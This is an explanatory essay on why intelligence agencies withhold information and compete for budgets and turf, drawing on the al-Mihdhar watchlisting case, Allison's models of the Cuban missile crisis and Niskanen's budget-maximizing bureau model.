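# Why security agencies hoard information and compete with one another

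## The agencies and what counts as hoarding

Security agencies are the parts of a government that gather secret information about threats, work out what it means and sometimes act on it. Most large states have several, which often keep information from one another and compete for money, tasks and credit, even when they face a common enemy. Much of the research on why they do so concerns the United States, where commissions and inspectors have published an unusual amount about how the agencies deal with each other.

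One well-documented case began in January 2000, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) watched operatives of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist group, meet in Malaysia. By the end of the meeting, according to Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), the CIA had a photograph of one participant, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and knew his full name, his passport number and that he held a multiple-entry visa for the United States. Its officers did not ask the State Department to put him on its watchlist, which would have barred him from the country. They also did not pass his travel details through the prescribed channel to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which hunts terrorists inside the United States. On January 15, al-Mihdhar arrived in Los Angeles with a companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms*. Between January and March, some 50 to 60 people read at least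 one of six CIA cables about the two men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). The CIA finally had al-Mihdhar watchlisted on August 23, 2001. Nineteen days later, he and al-Hazmi helped hijack American Airlines Flight 77 and crash it into the Pentagon.

Nobody can know whether a timely message would have stopped the attacks. The CIA's inspectors thought that earlier watchlisting could have kept al-Mihdhar from re-entering the country in July 2001, and that telling the FBI might have led to surveillance of both men. Passing on a name and visa details takes little effort, so the puzzle is why an agency would withhold information that another agency plainly needs.

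### The US intelligence community in late 2026

The US intelligence community consists of eighteen organizations. *Members of the IC*, the official list from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes two independent agencies, nine organizations (half the total) inside the Department of Defense, and seven spread across other departments. Congress created ODNI by a 2004 law to coordinate the other organizations.

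| Organization | Home | Main work | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Independent | Runs human sources abroad; analyzes intelligence of all kinds | Senior policymakers, including the president |
| ODNI | Independent | Coordinates the others; leads the president's daily brief | The president, Congress, senior officials |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense | Intercepts foreign signals; protects US information systems | Military commanders, policymakers, allies |
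| National Reconnaissance Office | Defense | Builds and operates reconnaissance satellites | Other agencies, including the CIA |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Defense | Turns imagery and mapping data into intelligence | Civilian and military leaders |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Defense | Produces intelligence on foreign armed forces | Commanders and defense planners |
| Intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force | Defense | Collect and analyze for military operations | Chiefly their own services |
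| FBI | Justice | Investigates and collects on threats to national security | Intelligence and law enforcement agencies |
| Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office | Justice | Coordinates intelligence on drug trafficking | Drug and security agencies |
| Bureau of Intelligence and Research | State | Analyzes others' collection and diplomatic reports | The secretary of state |
| Offices in Energy, Homeland Security and Treasury, plus Coast Guard Intelligence (also Homeland Security) | Three departments | Nuclear, border, financial and maritime subjects | Chiefly their own departments |

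The division of labor makes the agencies depend on one another. A National Reconnaissance Office satellite may take a picture, analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency may interpret it, and a CIA analyst may combine their finding with a spy's report before anything goes to the president. But the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau reports to the secretary of state, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency advises the secretary of defense. Each secretary's first concern is a department, and neither runs the whole intelligence community.

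The director of national intelligence has the broadest responsibility. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post on July 28, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, while the office was undergoing deep staff cuts. MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence* traces the cuts from an August 2025 plan to shed nearly half the workforce through four further rounds of layoffs in the summer of 2026. By November, Clayton was asking some of the dismissed employees to come back, according to NBC News reporting relayed in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, still director, would also run the White House cyber office for a time.

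In a Reuters story that The Straits Times published as *‘Little lily pads’*, officials said that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group inside ODNI that combines the agencies' views. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. Another version of the story, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds one official's remark that CIA analysts had recently begun co-writing some assessments again.

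### Telling hoarding from caution

*Share and Share Alike* (Sales, 2010) distinguishes horizontal from vertical information sharing. Horizontal sharing takes place between peers, such as the CIA and the FBI, or the United States and a foreign government. Vertical sharing runs through a hierarchy, as when an analyst reports to a supervisor. The two face different obstacles. An analyst may keep bad news from a supervisor for fear of losing a promotion, while a CIA manager, who has no superior at the FBI to fear, may withhold a report because of what the FBI might do with it.

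Hoarding here means withholding information from another agency that could lawfully use it, for reasons other than a real risk to sources or operations. This definition excludes withholding that the law requires. Before 2001, for example, legal rules restricted what the FBI's own intelligence and criminal investigators could tell each other. It also excludes withholding to protect sources and methods, the people and techniques agencies use to collect intelligence. If an enemy learns that someone in his circle is talking, the source may be killed and the reporting stops. Sales, who thinks agencies share far too little, grants that they sometimes have compelling reasons to refuse. He adds that the case for caution is stronger for operational plans than for general analysis, because an agency can lose both its source and its suspect if an arrest plan leaks.

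Agencies can reduce the risk to their sources. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a report by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes CIA "reports officers" who remove anything that would reveal the source before a report goes to the rest of the intelligence community. If the edited version would serve another agency just as well, the danger to the source is a poor excuse for sending nothing. But if only three people attended a meeting, any report of what they said points to one of them, however carefully someone edits it.

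An outsider can rarely apply even this test. The agency withholding a report is usually the one that knows how fragile the source is, and it can't prove the danger to a skeptic without exposing the source further. An officer protecting a reputation will give the same reason as one protecting a spy, and both may believe it. The public record also tends to overrepresent wrongly kept secrets, because an inquiry after a disaster may reveal them, while rightly kept ones tend to stay secret. Sales calls his conclusions "necessarily tentative" because so much about sharing remains classified.

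Even with unusual access, investigators could not settle the motive in the al-Mihdhar case. On January 5, 2000, an FBI officer working inside the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to the FBI about al-Mihdhar's travel, but it was never sent. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, this was apparently because the draft had the wrong format or needed editing. CBS News, reporting on the Justice Department's inquiry, said instead that the officer needed approval from a CIA deputy chief and never got it. Everyone involved said they remembered nothing about the document. Also on January 5, another officer at the center cabled colleagues that the information had gone to the FBI, and the CIA's inspectors could neither confirm nor rule out that it had.

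The Justice Department's inspectors nearly missed the unsent draft. They had no authority over the CIA and depended on it to supply documents. They found the draft in February 2004, well into their review, after noticing an unfamiliar title on a list of CIA documents that FBI employees had opened. The CIA's own inspectors had not obtained it, and they did not systematically interview officers at other agencies. Officials whom the CIA's inspectors criticized protested, in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, that nearly every charge they had managed to check had serious problems.

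Sales lists the case among his examples of hoarding and writes of the CIA's "refusal" in 2001 to alert other agencies. There is some evidence of animosity between the CIA and the FBI. The FBI supervisor who became a deputy chief of the CIA's bin Laden unit in 1999 told the Justice Department's inspectors that he "walked into a buzz saw" of hostility from CIA employees toward the FBI staff there.

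But much of the evidence fits ordinary administrative failure rather than deliberate hoarding. FBI staff in the unit could read the CIA's cables at their own desks, which would be odd if their CIA colleagues were determined to keep information from the FBI. The same supervisor said that he tried to read all the incoming cables but that there were too many for one person. The CIA also failed to tell the State Department, though its quarrel was with the FBI. The CIA's inspectors blamed overwork, confusion about who was responsible and bad management of the watchlisting program. Zegart's simplest explanation is that the CIA had never been in the habit of watchlisting al Qaeda operatives. The obligation did exist on paper, and the Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office of it in December 1999, less than a month before the Malaysia meeting.

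"Refusal" is therefore too strong a word for what the public record shows. The evidence suggests that the message was more likely left unfinished in a queue than deliberately stopped. The two are still related, because managers build reliable procedures for work that matters to them, and for years the CIA's managers gained very little from watchlisting. An agency can thus deprive another of information even when no officer decides to withhold it.

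A more recent dispute looks closer to deliberate withholding. Two former officials told Reuters that the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the National Counterterrorism Center, a part of ODNI, for several weeks in late 2025. The center's staff had tried to investigate the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, and The Straits Times reports that FBI leaders told the center's head they thought it was overstepping its authority. The dispute was over turf, meaning the tasks and subjects that an agency treats as its own. If the account is accurate and the center could lawfully have used what the FBI held back, the episode meets the definition of hoarding. The FBI did not respond to Reuters, and its leaders may have had reasons that the two former officials did not know or did not mention.

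### Who gives the orders and who pays

Two ideas from economics help explain why such conduct is hard to stop. The first is the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who has separate interests and information. For example, a builder knows better than the homeowner what a job requires and would like to be paid for more work. The homeowner can inspect the work, pay by results or look for an honest builder. All three remedies are weaker for intelligence. Secrecy makes inspection slow. Results are hard to measure, since a day on which an agency stopped an attack can look like any other. And presidents and members of Congress have only a few suppliers to choose from.

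Intelligence has a long chain of principals and agents, in which voters delegate to Congress, Congress to the president, the president to the heads of agencies, and the heads to their own managers. Instructions can lose force at each link. In December 1998 George Tenet, who then led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, wrote in a memorandum that "we are at war" with bin Laden and that he wanted no resources spared. His managers did not reorder their priorities in response. The CIA's inspectors found that they moved money out of counterterrorism programs to meet other needs, and shifted none into them from other CIA programs. Some of the diverted money did help counterterrorism indirectly, and Tenet and his senior staff had won extra funds from Congress.

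Tenet was also an agent with divided interests. As head of the intelligence community, he could move money between agencies, and in the five years before the attacks he did so six times to bring funds from other agencies to the CIA. None of the transfers supported programs against bin Laden.

The second idea is external cost, which is harm that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money, while the people downstream lose their fish. An agency that withholds a report keeps the benefit, such as sole credit or a free hand in an operation, while other agencies and the public suffer most of the damage.

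Suppose sharing a report would be worth G to the country, but the risk to the source carries an expected loss of r. The agency would also lose credit or control worth c to a rival, which would gain the same amount. The country benefits from sharing whenever G is greater than r. But because the agency receives only a fraction s of G, it benefits from sharing only when sG is greater than r + c.

With invented figures of G = 100, s = 1/20, r = 2 and c = 10, sharing the report would bring the country a net gain of 98. But the agency would gain 5 and lose 12, so it withholds the report.

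Without rivalry, c is zero, but if the risk to the source rises to 8, the agency still loses by sharing. It gains 5 and loses 8, though the country would gain 92. Even an agency with no interest in credit would guard its sources too closely, because it bears the whole loss when a source disappears and only a small part of the loss when another agency goes without a warning. This is excessive caution about a real risk, so it falls outside the definition of hoarding, but the agency that needed the report is no better off. Praise for cooperation might lower c, but excessive caution calls for someone outside the agency to weigh the risk against the gain.

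In practice, s is not zero, because agencies face blame and inquiries after a disaster and their officers care whether people die. Its size depends on who assigns blame and rewards, and on whether they can see who withheld what.

None of the quantities in this sum refers to a particular enemy. Whether a spy's report concerns a Soviet missile or an al Qaeda traveler, the agency still has a source to lose and a rival to worry about. But the enemy may matter in other ways. A frightening one could raise G so much that even a small share of it outweighs everything else, and agencies could meet an unfamiliar one with habits that suited its predecessor. Zegart attributes the failures before September 11 both to the change of enemy and to older causes. For four decades, the CIA had followed Cold War procedures that gave it little need to keep foreign terrorists out of the country. But in an earlier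 article, *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), she traces the failure to change those procedures to the nature of bureaucratic organizations, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government, all of which predate al Qaeda.

The incentive to withhold information could come from the enemy an agency faces or from the way governments fund, staff and supervise their agencies. If it comes from the enemy, hoarding should rise or fall when the enemy changes; otherwise, agencies should behave much the same way against the Soviet Union, al Qaeda and any later enemy.

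## Allison's models of routine and bargaining in the Cuban missile crisis

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's advisers argued for a week about how to respond, the Navy blockaded the island, and the Soviet Union eventually withdrew the missiles. Most early accounts described each government as if it were one person weighing its moves. Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, looked for causes in the routines of each government's organizations and the bargaining among its officials.

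The paper led to an article in 1969, a book called *Essence of Decision* in 1971 and a revised edition, written with Philip Zelikow, in 1999. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) call the work a landmark in the study of bureaucracy and foreign policy but criticize much of it. Allison was not writing about hoarding, but his models suggest two possible mechanisms for it if agencies withhold information because of how governments work, regardless of who the enemy is.

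Allison explains his approach with a game of chess. A viewer who can see only the moves will assume that one player is choosing them in order to win. After several games, the viewer may suspect that a loose alliance of organizations controls the pieces, each moving its own set by a fixed routine. Or several players may share control of the pieces and bargain over the moves. Black might then lose a knight without gaining anything in return, because the loss makes the black rook the chief guardian of the palace on its side of the board.

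An analyst who assumes a single player is using Model I, which the book calls the rational actor model. Its unit of analysis is an action chosen by a nation. The nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences, and it picks the option that best serves its goals. The analyst therefore explains an action by finding the goal it served. Such a nation cannot hoard information, because no part of it can keep a secret from the rest. Allison writes that, under this model, only confusion or conspiracy can explain an unheeded warning.

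### The organizational-process model

Model II, the organizational-process model, takes the output of organizations as its unit of analysis. It starts from Herbert Simon and James March's idea of bounded rationality. People have too little time, memory and attention to compare every option, so they use simple rules and often accept the first option that is good enough.

A government copes with these limits by dividing its problems among organizations. In the United States, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department military matters and the CIA intelligence. Each needs some power to act alone on its share of the work, or nothing would get done. Each also develops its own view of the world, because it receives selected information, recruits certain kinds of people and promotes those who serve its mission. But few important problems fall within a single organization's area,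 so what each one does affects the others.

Hundreds of people in an organization coordinate by following standard procedures. Allison compares them to a football team, in which each player carries out a rehearsed play instead of doing whatever he thinks the moment requires. Leaders can choose among existing procedures but can seldom create a new one quickly. In 1914 Tsar Nicholas II could order only full mobilization or none, because the Russian army had no routine for partial mobilization.

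Organizations search for a new approach only when something has gone wrong, and they look first near the symptom and near what they already do. In March 1940 General George Marshall asked for a branch within the Army's intelligence staff to evaluate intelligence. The staff grew, but most of the new people joined its existing work against spies and subversives, which still took up nearly all its effort at the end of 1941. Large changes usually come only after an undeniable failure, when outsiders demand reform and new people replace some of the old ones.

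Organizations also dislike having to guess what other organizations will do, so they agree on budget shares and areas of responsibility. Anyone who enters another's area upsets the agreement. On this account, an agency defends its turf partly because settled boundaries make its own work predictable.

The model's main prediction is that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it did today. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers, among other signals, but the Navy's activity on December 7 was the same as on December 6. Allison also expects leaders to get "incomplete and distorted" reports from each organization about its part of a problem. This can happen without ill will, because reports take time to travel upward, people at every level must discard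 most of what they receive, and those who choose what a superior reads rarely see the superior's problem.

### Routine in the missile crisis

The Soviet forces took great care to hide their shipment to Cuba, even issuing winter clothing to some units. Yet Heitchue (2022) writes that they made no attempt to conceal the missile sites from the air, although they knew what a U-2 could photograph. It is hard to see why a single planner would deceive his own soldiers about their destination and then leave the missiles in the open. Heitchue attributes the lapse to standard practice. The Soviet habit of building sites in the same pattern also helped the Americans. Colonel Wright, an American intelligence officer, noticed that the antiaircraft missiles in western Cuba formed a trapezoid, as they did around strategic missiles in the Soviet Union.

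Routine explains such details well, but there are usually other explanations. Bendor and Hammond point out that the Soviets may have had sound engineering reasons for laying out their sites as they did.

On the American side, routine delayed information that nobody was trying to hide. On September 19 the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. A CIA agent had seen the rear of a strategic missile there on September 12, but his report did not reach headquarters until September 21. A faster route would have put the agents in more danger. Refugees had also reported that Fidel Castro's private pilot was boasting of atomic weapons. That report sat among thousands in Florida, where CIA staff had learned to be skeptical. Refugee reports of missiles in Cuba for 1959, before the Soviet Union had sent any arms, made a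 file five inches thick.

Another clue did reach Washington in time. Shipping analysts noticed that two Soviet vessels with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, and correctly concluded that the cargo must be bulky. But they knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, so they saw no significance in the choice of vessel, and no one took the clue as a warning.

Kennedy's advisers, the ExCom, depended on organizations to tell them what they could do. Many of them wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force offered a plan with as many as 500 sorties, which would also hit airports and storage depots, and said that a smaller strike could not guarantee success. Its planners had excluded the smaller strike because they classed the missiles as "mobile." In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days,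 and the surgical strike became an option again. By then the president had already chosen the blockade, partly because of an estimate that only the Air Force could make and that nobody outside it had examined closely.

Allison's evidence about the blockade is weaker. The British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. According to memoirs of the period, Kennedy agreed at once and overruled the Navy's objections. Allison doubted this account. On the first Friday of the blockade, an American destroyer boarded a freighter 180 miles northeast of Nassau, after trailing it since about 10:30 the night before. Allison calculated that the destroyer must have started on the Navy's original line, 500 miles from Cuba's eastern tip, and concluded that the Navy had not moved the line as ordered.

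Allison conceded that any alternative to the official story must be "somewhat speculative," but then stated as fact that the blockade line had not moved. One ship's likely course is weak evidence that the Navy disregarded the president. There is more direct testimony of friction. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked how the Navy would handle a Soviet captain who refused to answer questions, Admiral George Anderson waved a book of regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there."

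### The bureaucratic politics model

In Model III, the bureaucratic politics model, the unit of analysis is a political outcome, the result of bargaining among officials. The players are officeholders such as the secretary of state or the director of the CIA. Each player's job brings duties, allies and a place in the established channels through which a government handles each kind of question. The stakes include the national interest as the player sees it, the interests of the player's organization, favorite programs, friends and personal standing. Power comes from formal authority, expertise, outside support, skill in using these advantages, and a reputation for winning. Losing an argument damages that reputation, so players are selective about which arguments they enter.

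Allison sums up how an official's job shapes his views in the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit." In a dispute over the B-36 bomber after the Second World War, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force told Congress that it could destroy distant targets without costly ground campaigns. Both men could have been sincere, because each had spent his days with people and problems that made his conclusion look obvious.

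In this model, officials handle information according to how passing it on would affect them. Allison does not state this as a general proposition, but his account of September 1962 repeatedly illustrates it. Cuba had been a sore subject for Kennedy since the CIA-organized invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed in April 1961. With congressional elections approaching, he publicly denied that there were offensive missiles on the island. Republican Senator Kenneth Keating suggested there might be, and War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* notes that many officials were readier to dismiss the idea because it came from a partisan source.

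John McCone, who led the CIA, shared Keating's suspicion. He told Kennedy so in August, got a cool reception and left for his honeymoon in France. From there he sent a series of telegrams about missiles to his deputy, General Marshall Carter, who was reluctant to circulate them outside the agency. Carter's reluctance is the closest thing to hoarding in the episode, although the telegrams contained McCone's reasoning rather than new reports from Cuba. Circulating them might have changed little. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) quotes the CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, who thought that nearly all of the government's Soviet experts would have opposed McCone even if he had stayed in Washington to argue.

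Kennedy in turn ordered that any intelligence about offensive missiles go only to a short list of people under a special code word, because officials who disagreed with the administration were passing material to Congress and the press.

### The U-2 dispute and the photo gap

Between September 5 and October 14, no U-2 flew over western Cuba, a period Republican critics called the "photo gap." Allison's explanation of the gap's last ten days has become a well-known story about rivalry between agencies.

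On October 4 the Committee on Overhead Reconnaissance, the interagency body that planned U-2 flights, decided to send one over western Cuba. The Defense Department then argued that the Air Force should take over the flights, because the Soviets might shoot the plane down and the pilot should therefore be an officer in uniform. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence operation and so belonged to the CIA, whose U-2s were also better equipped to evade antiaircraft missiles. On October 9 the committee approved a flight plan with an Air Force pilot. According to speculation that Allison reports from intelligence officials, an Air Force U-2 tried the flight that day and lost engine power. After a second round of argument, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes, and one of them took the pictures on October 14. Allison concluded that, because many jobs fall between jurisdictions and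 "vigorous organizations are imperialistic," some such delay was nearly inevitable.

But when Allison applies the bureaucratic politics model in the same paper, he attributes the ten-day delay to the committee members' fear of losing a plane over Cuba. Both causes may have contributed, but he does not say how much of the delay each explains.

Later archival work focuses on the weeks before October 4. Holland traces the gap to a meeting on September 10 in the office of McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. A U-2 had recently strayed into Soviet airspace, and another had just gone down over China. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared an international outcry if the same thing happened over Cuba. He proposed replacing the month's remaining long flight with four short ones, two offshore and two briefly crossing central or eastern Cuba. Carter, standing in for McCone, was badly outranked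 and gave way. Kennedy approved the schedule the next morning.

Weather made the restriction worse. The CIA aborted any flight if forecasters expected cloud over more than a quarter of the area, and it was hurricane season, so dividing the work among four flights stretched it over many more days. The CIA and the committee stopped asking for flights over the west because the White House had let them know it would refuse, so Kennedy could claim that he had approved every request he received.

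In *Blind over Cuba*, Barrett and Holland follow the story through the later congressional inquiries. Coffey, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, summarizes their finding that Bundy and Rusk's restrictions caused the gap, not bureaucratic infighting or bad weather. Barrett also argues, in an interview listed in The CyberWire's *From the Vault* (2012), that the administration covered up its actions. A cover-up would help explain why an account written in the 1960s put so much weight on the quarrel over pilots.

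The dates support Barrett and Holland on the main point, that White House caution caused more of the delay than agency rivalry did. Holland gives September 17 or 18 as the earliest time when a U-2 could have photographed evidence of the missiles near San Cristóbal. The photographs were taken on October 14, 27 days after the first of those dates, and 17 of the 27 days had passed before the dispute over pilots began. The CIA and the Air Force were not solely responsible for the last ten days either. The State Department spent some of that time pressing for a less risky method, and it obtained a study of alternatives to the U-2, due on October 9. Still, even a short delay could have mattered a great deal, because the photographs came only days before the first missiles would have been ready to fire.

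The caution itself came from distrust. On September 10 Bundy asked the committee's chairman whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. He and Rusk believed that the CIA and the Pentagon had trapped Kennedy at the Bay of Pigs, and they did not want it to happen again. This was a conflict between a principal and his agents rather than between two agencies competing for a job, but it had a similar effect on what the government knew.

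The U-2 case is easy to misuse as evidence of hoarding. The CIA and the Air Force were fighting over who would collect the pictures, and neither had any to withhold. They also did not yet know that the missiles were there, so the dispute cannot show how agencies behave once they agree that they face an emergency.

### Objections to the models

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, objected in 1972 that the bureaucratic politics model understates the president's power. The president chooses most of the important players, tends to choose people who share his values, and sets the rules they play by. When he takes an interest in a question, he can make the bureaucracy give him options. Robert Art added in 1973 that senior officials often think alike. Before Harry Truman intervened in Korea and Lyndon Johnson intervened in the Dominican Republic, their leading officials agreed on the need for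 force once they thought nothing less would work. Art also argued that when advisers disagree, the president has more freedom to do as he likes.

Bendor and Hammond argue that people who want the same thing can still quarrel over how to get it, so a heated meeting does not prove that the participants were defending different interests. The members of the ExCom may have disagreed only about means. The bargaining model also treats policy as a result that no single player intended, yet by the end of the debate Kennedy and his closest advisers preferred the blockade. Officials' positions did not always follow from their jobs, either. McNamara ran the Defense Department but argued against the air strike that the military chiefs wanted. Allison allows for such exceptions by adding personality, past commitments and personal debts to the model. Bendor and Hammond reply that a model with so many variables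 can hardly explain even one case.

Their own typology classifies models of policymaking by whether there is one decision maker or several, whether multiple decision makers share goals, whether decision makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. These criteria produce twelve types. Leaving information aside, Allison's models fit the typology as follows.

| | Perfectly rational | Imperfectly rational |
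|---|---|---|
| One decision maker | Rational actor | None of the three |
| Several, with the same goals | None of the three | Organizational process, at first glance |
| Several, with conflicting goals | Bureaucratic politics, at first glance | Organizational process and bureaucratic politics, on closer reading |

The two models overlap because Allison attributes conflicting priorities and imperial ambitions to his routine-bound organizations, and misunderstandings and short attention spans to his bargaining officials. For example, he tells the U-2 story as a case of organizational process, although much of it consists of two organizations bargaining over turf.

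Bendor and Hammond also show that one of the organizational-process model's central claims does not follow from its assumptions. Allison infers from organizations' simple procedures that their behavior is simple and predictable, but simple rules can generate complicated behavior. For example, a rule might multiply the last value, x, by 3.7 and by (1 − x) to get the next value. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and it never settles down. An observer would probably think the numbers were random. The inference fails even if no agency follows such a rule.

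A more familiar problem is that agencies have many rules, some of which conflict. Bendor and Hammond give the example of a judge, whose decision may be hard to predict even for someone who knows every precedent. An intelligence officer likewise has instructions both to protect sources and to inform other agencies. An outsider who knows both instructions cannot predict from them alone what will happen to a particular cable.

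They also object that Allison reversed Simon's view of routines. For Simon, routines let organizations do what no individual could, by allowing many people to work on parts of a problem at once and become expert in them. Allison makes organizations look like obstacles by comparing them with a perfectly rational leader. They would look much better compared with real people who had no procedures. For example, the agent's report reached Washington two days late because the channel was slow, but without that channel it would not have arrived.

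The 1999 edition renamed the organizational-process model, but Bernstein (2000) contends in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it neither explains the missile crisis nor resolves some of the conceptual problems of the original.

### What survives

Krasner's objection is strongest for a crisis like the one Allison chose, in which the president gave one question most of his attention, and much weaker for ordinary information sharing. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 test by Wilfrid Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Few presidents will ever hear about one suspect's travel plans. Subordinates also have the greatest advantage over a superior who does not know he is missing something, and a superior can easily be unaware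 of a report that was never shared.

The overlap between the models matters less if investigators use them to ask two questions about a report that failed to arrive: whether the sender had a working procedure for sending it, and whether anyone stood to lose if it was sent. A failure of routine should keep information from friends and rivals alike, while a sender protecting an interest should be more selective about whom to withhold it from. By this test, the al-Mihdhar case looks mostly like a failure of routine, and the FBI's reported dispute with the National Counterterrorism Center looks like the defense of an interest.

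The test is limited because an agency's interests also shape its routines, as the CIA's neglect of watchlisting suggests. Someone investigating a late report may find only officers following the rules, even if the agency's interests shaped those rules.

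## Competition for budgets, influence and autonomy

Allison's models do not specify what an agency's interests are. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen proposed that the head of a government bureau seeks the largest possible budget, much as a company seeks profit. Other scholars have argued that agencies care more about autonomy or influence. An agency that wants money has reason to hide different information than an agency that wants influence with the president.

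### A bureau that wants the largest budget

Niskanen's model has two parties, a bureau and the sponsor that pays for it. For a US agency, the sponsor is Congress. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, write the value that the sponsor places on a quantity of output, Q, as

B(Q) = aQ − bQ²

The sponsor will pay up to B for Q units, and each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. The cost of producing them is

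C(Q) = cQ + dQ²

so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The constants a, b, c and d are all positive. Only the bureau knows C. The sponsor reveals what it would pay for each quantity, and the bureau picks the quantity that brings the largest budget while still covering its costs.

The best quantity for the public is the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most. At that point, one more unit would add as much to cost as to value:

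a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, so Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

The bureau goes further. Its budget is still growing with output, so it expands until the budget only just covers the cost:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², so Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This is exactly twice the efficient quantity.

Suppose a = 100, c = 20, and b and d are both 1. The efficient output is 20 units, which cost 800 and are worth 1,600 to the sponsor. The bureau instead produces 40 units, which cost 2,400 and are worth 2,400, so the surplus of 800 disappears. The fortieth unit costs 99 and is worth only 21. The sponsor still accepts the offer, because the alternative in the model is to get nothing.

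If production is cheap, the bureau stops increasing output when the sponsor's valuation peaks, at Q = a/2b, because a larger output would bring a smaller budget. In this example, the peak is at 50 units. With d = 0.2, the bureau could cover its costs up to about 67 units, but at 50 it receives 2,500, needs only 1,500, and can spend the rest on unnecessary staff.

All of this depends on the sponsor not knowing the agency's costs. A sponsor that knew them in the first example could order 20 units and pay 800. Secrecy helps an intelligence agency keep this advantage over its sponsor. A town that wants its roads repaired can ask what neighboring towns pay, but few people outside an intelligence agency can say what it should cost to recruit a spy in a foreign ministry.

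The agency also supplies much of what its sponsor knows about the threat, and so affects how much the sponsor will pay. If an alarming estimate raises a from 100 to 120, the agency produces 50 units instead of 40 and its budget rises from 2,400 to 3,500, although the way it works has not changed.

If a second agency did similar work, the sponsor might be able to compare their prices. A bureau of the kind Niskanen describes would therefore have reason to hide its methods and costs from other agencies. It might share finished reports freely if they advertised its work.

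By 1975, as Sales notes, Niskanen had changed his mind and thought bureaucrats maximize the discretionary budget, the gap between what the bureau receives and the least it could spend to do the job. In the first example, that gap is widest at 20 units. The bureau would then produce the efficient quantity but charge 1,600 for work that costs 800, so the sponsor would be no better off.

Miller and Moe find the legislature's behavior in Niskanen's model odd. It doesn't try to get a good bargain, and it leaves the final choice to the bureau, although real legislatures decide budgets themselves. Niskanen argued that members who want a lot of a service tend to sit on the committee that oversees it, and that the committee then gives the full legislature a choice between a large budget and nothing. But Miller and Moe point out that earlier studies of Congress had found its appropriations committees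 frugal. When they rebuilt the model with a legislature that bargains, budget-maximizing bureaucrats did not necessarily produce too much. The result depended mainly on how the legislature organized itself and supervised the bureau.

### What the published budgets reveal

Two programs account for most US intelligence spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the director of national intelligence manages the National Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that serves policymakers or several departments, including everything the CIA and ODNI do. An under secretary of defense manages the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for tactical intelligence that serves military operations. Some activities receive money from both.

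Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the national program in fiscal 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*) and $30.9 billion for the military one (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*). The earlier appropriations below come from the same articles. The 2027 requests come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The Defense Department adopted "Department of War" as a second name in 2025.

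| Fiscal year | National program ($ billion) | Military program ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, appropriated | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025, appropriated | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026, appropriated | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

More than four-fifths of the increase requested for 2027 would go to the program that the Pentagon manages. That could reflect a successful bid by the military for a larger share, a change in what its commanders need, or a transfer of existing work from another account. Outsiders cannot tell which, or even whether the CIA gained or lost relative to the NSA, because neither ODNI nor the Pentagon releases a breakdown. The totals also leave out some drone programs whose main purpose is not intelligence, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence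 budget of $30.9 billion*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense.

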